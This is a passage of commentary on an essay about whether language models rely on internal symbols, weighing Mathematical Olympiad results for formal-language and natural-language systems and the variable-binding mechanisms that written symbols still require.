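The results are much weaker evidence of what happens inside the models. The developers haven't published the full details of how the models found them, and the models probably wrote equations and may have run programs. The essay argues that this use of symbols doesn't vindicate symbolic theories of thought, because the symbols are external tools, much as they are for a mathematician with pen and paper. It cites results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2024, a DeepMind system that had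 to reason in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal level, after people had translated the problems for it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold.

The comparison shows that a model can reason well without a formal language imposed from outside, but not that it lacks internal symbols. A model that has written "let *x* = 3" must still connect *x* with 3, and not with the value of *y*, when it reads that line again. Written symbols reduce how much a model has to compute in one pass, but using them requires binding and dereferencing. The experiments that traced these mechanisms used short, controlled texts, and it is an open question whether the same mechanisms track variables in a long proof.
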